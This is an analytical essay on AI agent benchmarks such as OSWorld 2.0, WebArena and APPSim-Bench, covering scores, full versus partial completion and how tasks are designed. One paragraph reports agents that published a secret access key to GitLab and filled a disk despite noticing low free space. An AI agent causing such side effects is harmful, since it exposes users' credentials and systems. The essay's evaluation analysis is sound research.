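Tests in controlled copies of apps can be harder than tests in live ones, judging by a rough comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores. The model completed 59.4% of tasks in *APPSim-Bench*'s rebuilt Chinese apps and 86.2% in MobileWorld-Real's live apps. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. A third of *APPSim-Bench*'s tasks require counting, arithmetic or comparing numbers, and its scripts accept only an exact result. The two tests also gave the model different instructions and tools.

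Task length explains only part of the low scores. The four best agents completed 56–59% of tasks that take a person up to 5 steps, 52–54% of those that take 6 to 10, and 27–33% of longer ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.9% on the shortest tasks, less than 9 points above its overall score, so most of its failures would remain even if every task were short.

Live benchmarks involve compromises too. MobileWorld-Real leaves out tasks that depend on a particular past order, shopping cart or bank card, because testers can't reliably restore those conditions. That excludes requests such as "order what I had last Friday", which an assistant with access to someone's phone should be well placed to handle.

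Other benchmarks recreate some of the disorder under controlled conditions. In *OSWorld 2.0*, a new email or chat message can arrive while the agent is working, and the agent has to notice it and change its plan. Every agent faces the same change, but only 10 of the 108 tasks include one.

### From two minutes to an hour and a half

By mid-2026, the best models scored close to the maximum on OSWorld. R&D World (2026) lists 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the benchmark. In August, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) reported 90.2% for an agent system from a company in Zhejiang, China.

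XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because it considered the original OSWorld tasks too short and narrow. The median task takes a person about two minutes in OSWorld, while the median workflow in OSWorld 2.0 takes about 1.6 hours. The new tasks involve an average of 2.44 apps or services, up from 1.35. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps on the new tasks, while agents averaged about 30 on the old ones.

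One workflow is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to:

- follow a PDF guide to an old-fashioned reimbursement website
- find the right amount among receipts, emails and bank records
- recover the employee's details from an earlier report
- deal with an email that arrives partway through
- ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim

The request can be one sentence because much of the information is in the files and accounts. This is closer to how people delegate work than an instruction that lists every detail. The benchmark uses 31 self-hosted websites, including copies of email and banking services, so that their content stays fixed.

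Six models have scores on both benchmarks from about the same period. "Full" is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement, and "partial" gives credit for the requirements it met in unfinished tasks:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, full | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | 79.5% | 13.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
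| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |

The order hardly changes, but the distances do. On OSWorld-Verified, MiniMax M3 is 8 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and looks like a slightly weaker alternative. On the longer workflows, Opus completes more than four times as many. Small differences near the top of an easy benchmark can become large ones on harder work. (Those between the middle models are still small: Qwen-UI-Agent's lead over GPT-5.5 in full completion is a single task.)

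Agents complete a smaller share of the longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. Of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, no model completed more than 10%, and none of the models compared completed any workflow longer than that. Raising the step limit doesn't help every agent. GPT-5.5's full completion rate was about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

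Still, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the long workflows, far more than if each were a chain of 48 independent OSWorld tasks. An agent with an 83.4% success rate on OSWorld would finish such a chain with probability 0.834⁴⁸, or about 0.02%. Claude must either recover from some of its mistakes or find many of the extra steps easier than a typical OSWorld task.

Length isn't the only cause of the failures. According to XLANG Lab, agents usually operate the programs competently but forget constraints, miss new messages, guess when they should ask the user, and skip the final check. They did worst on tasks that required finding information missing from the request, keeping track of many items, or choosing between conflicting records. They spent less than 7% of their activity on recovery and repair combined. Only 6 of the 108 tasks test whether an agent asks the user at the right time, so mistakes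 there can't be the main cause of the low overall score.

Measuring the effect of length alone requires holding the component tasks fixed. *ChainWorld* (2026) makes this possible by joining existing OSWorld tasks into longer workloads and keeping their original checks. But the joined tasks are less closely related than the parts of a real workflow, such as an expense claim, so this test would miss some of what makes real workflows hard.

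### Full and partial completion

The June scores are already out of date. By September 2026, companies had announced OSWorld 2.0 scores above 70%, but these count partial completion.

The partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passes, with some checkpoints counting more than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, charts full completion, while the tracker Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it shows the differences between them more clearly. The same agent can therefore score 73% on one site and 28% on another.

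Steel.dev lists the full completion rate of Sai, an agent from Simular, as 28.25%. On the other 72% of workflows, someone would have to find out what was missing and finish the job. But Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took Sai's 73% score to mean that roughly three quarters of tasks "could be handled without human intervention".

| Agent | Who ran the test | Full | Partial | Conditions |
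|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% | Presumably the same as Fable 5.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | August version, Meta's own control software |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 500-step limit |
| Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular's own agent system |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 500-step limit |
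| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not given | 72.6% | Only tasks that work offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | not given | 69.2% | Only offline tasks, best of three runs |

Most of these figures come from Steel.dev's records. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, reproduces Anthropic's scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, labels the 72.6% as a partial score on the offline tasks and gives no rate of full completion. Anthropic released a newer model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so 41.7% may no longer be the highest score.

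Claude Opus 5's full completion rate is 8 points higher in Anthropic's test than in the one by Snorkel AI, a company that helped create the benchmark. Changes in the test therefore probably explain part of the apparent doubling since June, from 20.6% to 41.7%. The rise in Snorkel AI's test, from 20.6% for Opus 4.8 to 31.4% for Opus 5, is a more conservative estimate of progress, although those two runs may also have used different releases of the tasks.

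The ranking also depends on the measure. In Snorkel AI's test, Sai has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but finishes fewer workflows, presumably because it more often completes most of a workflow but not all of it.

The two scores together also show how much of its unfinished tasks an agent completes on average. Finished tasks count as 100% in the partial score. If the rest average x, then Claude Opus 4.8's June result gives 20.6 + 0.794x = 54.8, so x is about 43%. For Fable 5.1 in September, x is about 62%. Work that is 62% complete may save someone time if the remaining steps are obvious, but if the agent has entered a wrong figure somewhere in an expense claim, finding it could take longer than doing the claim from scratch.

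Neither score drops when an agent causes harm during a task. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent published a project on GitLab, a site for sharing code, with a secret access key in one of its files. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. OSWorld 2.0 reports these side effects separately.

### Tasks completed without the interface

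A desktop score may also be a poor measure of how well an agent uses a graphical interface. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of OSWorld, *What Does OSWorld Tell Us About AI's Ability to Use Computers?*, found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and could replace much of the clicking with short programs in another 30%. It also described most tasks as simple, with fewer than ten steps, and found serious errors in about a tenth of all tasks.

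Agents now rely heavily on typed commands, which account for 40.7% of Qwen-UI-Agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0. In one task, Qwen-UI-Agent had to find a photo of a particular city among many images. It used a script to combine them into a single picture and view them all at once, which is much faster than opening each file. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, direct calls to programs and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between these methods and the interface.

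Steelman Labs objects that agents that avoid the interface won't generalize to software where they have to use it. The objection is weaker for a task like sorting a folder of photos, because the user has no reason to care whether the agent clicked. It is stronger for a government tax portal or a phone app, where the agent may have no access to the underlying files. XLANG Lab's own analysis gives the objection some support, since GPT-5.5 did well when a task had structured data to work on and less well when important constraints appeared only on the screen.

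Two agents with the same OSWorld score could perform very differently when typed commands are unavailable, so a developer whose agent will work mainly through websites and apps should check how much of its score depended on them.

### Websites

Developers of web agents were reporting scores near 90% on WebVoyager, a popular benchmark with tasks on 15 well-known websites. In 2025, *An Illusion of Progress?* found that a simple agent relying on Google Search could complete 51% of those tasks. Many only required finding a fact, which a search engine can often do without the agent using the website.

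The same paper introduced Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. OpenAI's Operator, which had scored 87% on WebVoyager, completed 61% of the new tasks. Browser Use, an open-source agent, fell from a reported 89% to 30%, about the same score as a much simpler agent from early 2024. Scores fell both because the tasks changed and because the scoring was stricter. The new tasks covered more websites and were harder to solve by searching. People also judged the results, whereas earlier scores had often come from developers' own tests with automated judges.

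WebArena uses working copies of websites instead of live ones, which makes its results easier to repeat. In the Qwen-UI-Agent team's tests, with corrected answers and scripts, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 71.9% of the tasks and Qwen-UI-Agent 73.6%, compared with a published human score of 78.2%. Agents that score this close to people on WebArena can still fail most of OSWorld 2.0's workflows. Many of those workflows also run on copied websites, so the use of copies is a poor explanation for either score.

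### What "real-world" should mean

A benchmark could represent the requests people make, the time they spend on tasks, or the economic value of the work. Most benchmark creators measure none of these and instead collect tasks that seem realistic to them.

For *APPSim-Bench*, 15 volunteers described things they do on their phones, and researchers turned these into templates. XLANG Lab tried four methods for OSWorld 2.0:

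| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained annotators who studied software and wrote tasks | About 90% of the final tasks |
| Interviews with people in the relevant jobs | Good tasks, but expensive to collect |
| Questionnaires | Few usable tasks, because people misjudged the complexity and rarely supplied missing details |
| Tasks written by a language model | Many ideas, but with recurring faults |

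The language model invented unrealistic files, combined barely related operations, and overlooked other ways to solve a task, which made the scoring easy to cheat. XLANG Lab used the model's proposals only for ideas. The many datasets in which a model writes or expands the instructions may have similar problems. Their tasks can be numerous and varied without resembling anything a person would need to do.

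The annotators learned about unfamiliar professions from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and online discussions, and also drew on their own work. These sources may suggest a plausible task for an accountant, but they don't show how often accountants do it. XLANG Lab says that complete professional workflows are rarely public because they contain sensitive data, so tutorials and isolated problems are easier to find.

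To estimate economic relevance, the team matched its tasks to groups of occupations and weighted them by the wages paid in those occupations. Document preparation accounts for 23.8% of the total, software and databases for 17.8%, and finance and operations analysis for 16.3%. The benchmark therefore includes well-paid kinds of work, but the weighting doesn't establish that the tasks represent those occupations, since one spreadsheet task may stand in for a whole profession.

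*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analyzes requests to the agent in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Personal use made up 55% of requests, work 30% and education 16%. The ten most common of 90 task types accounted for 55% of requests, so real demand is repetitive too. A dataset that repeats a few kinds of task isn't unrealistic for that reason alone, although they may not be the kinds people request most.

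Comet's users don't represent everyone, and people tend to ask for what they believe an agent can do. If agents fail at long expense claims, users will stop giving them to agents, and these tasks will look rare in the usage data. A benchmark that copied current requests exactly would then leave out the tasks where better agents would help most.

An agent's success rate can be much higher when every request counts equally than when requests are weighted by how long they take a person. In an invented example, 90 of a user's 100 requests resemble OSWorld tasks and take a person 2 minutes each, while 10 resemble OSWorld 2.0 workflows and take 96 minutes each. With Claude Opus 4.8's success rates of 83.4% and 20.6%, the agent completes 77% of the requests. But the long workflows make up 84% of the time the user would have spent, so the completed requests account for only about 31% of that time.
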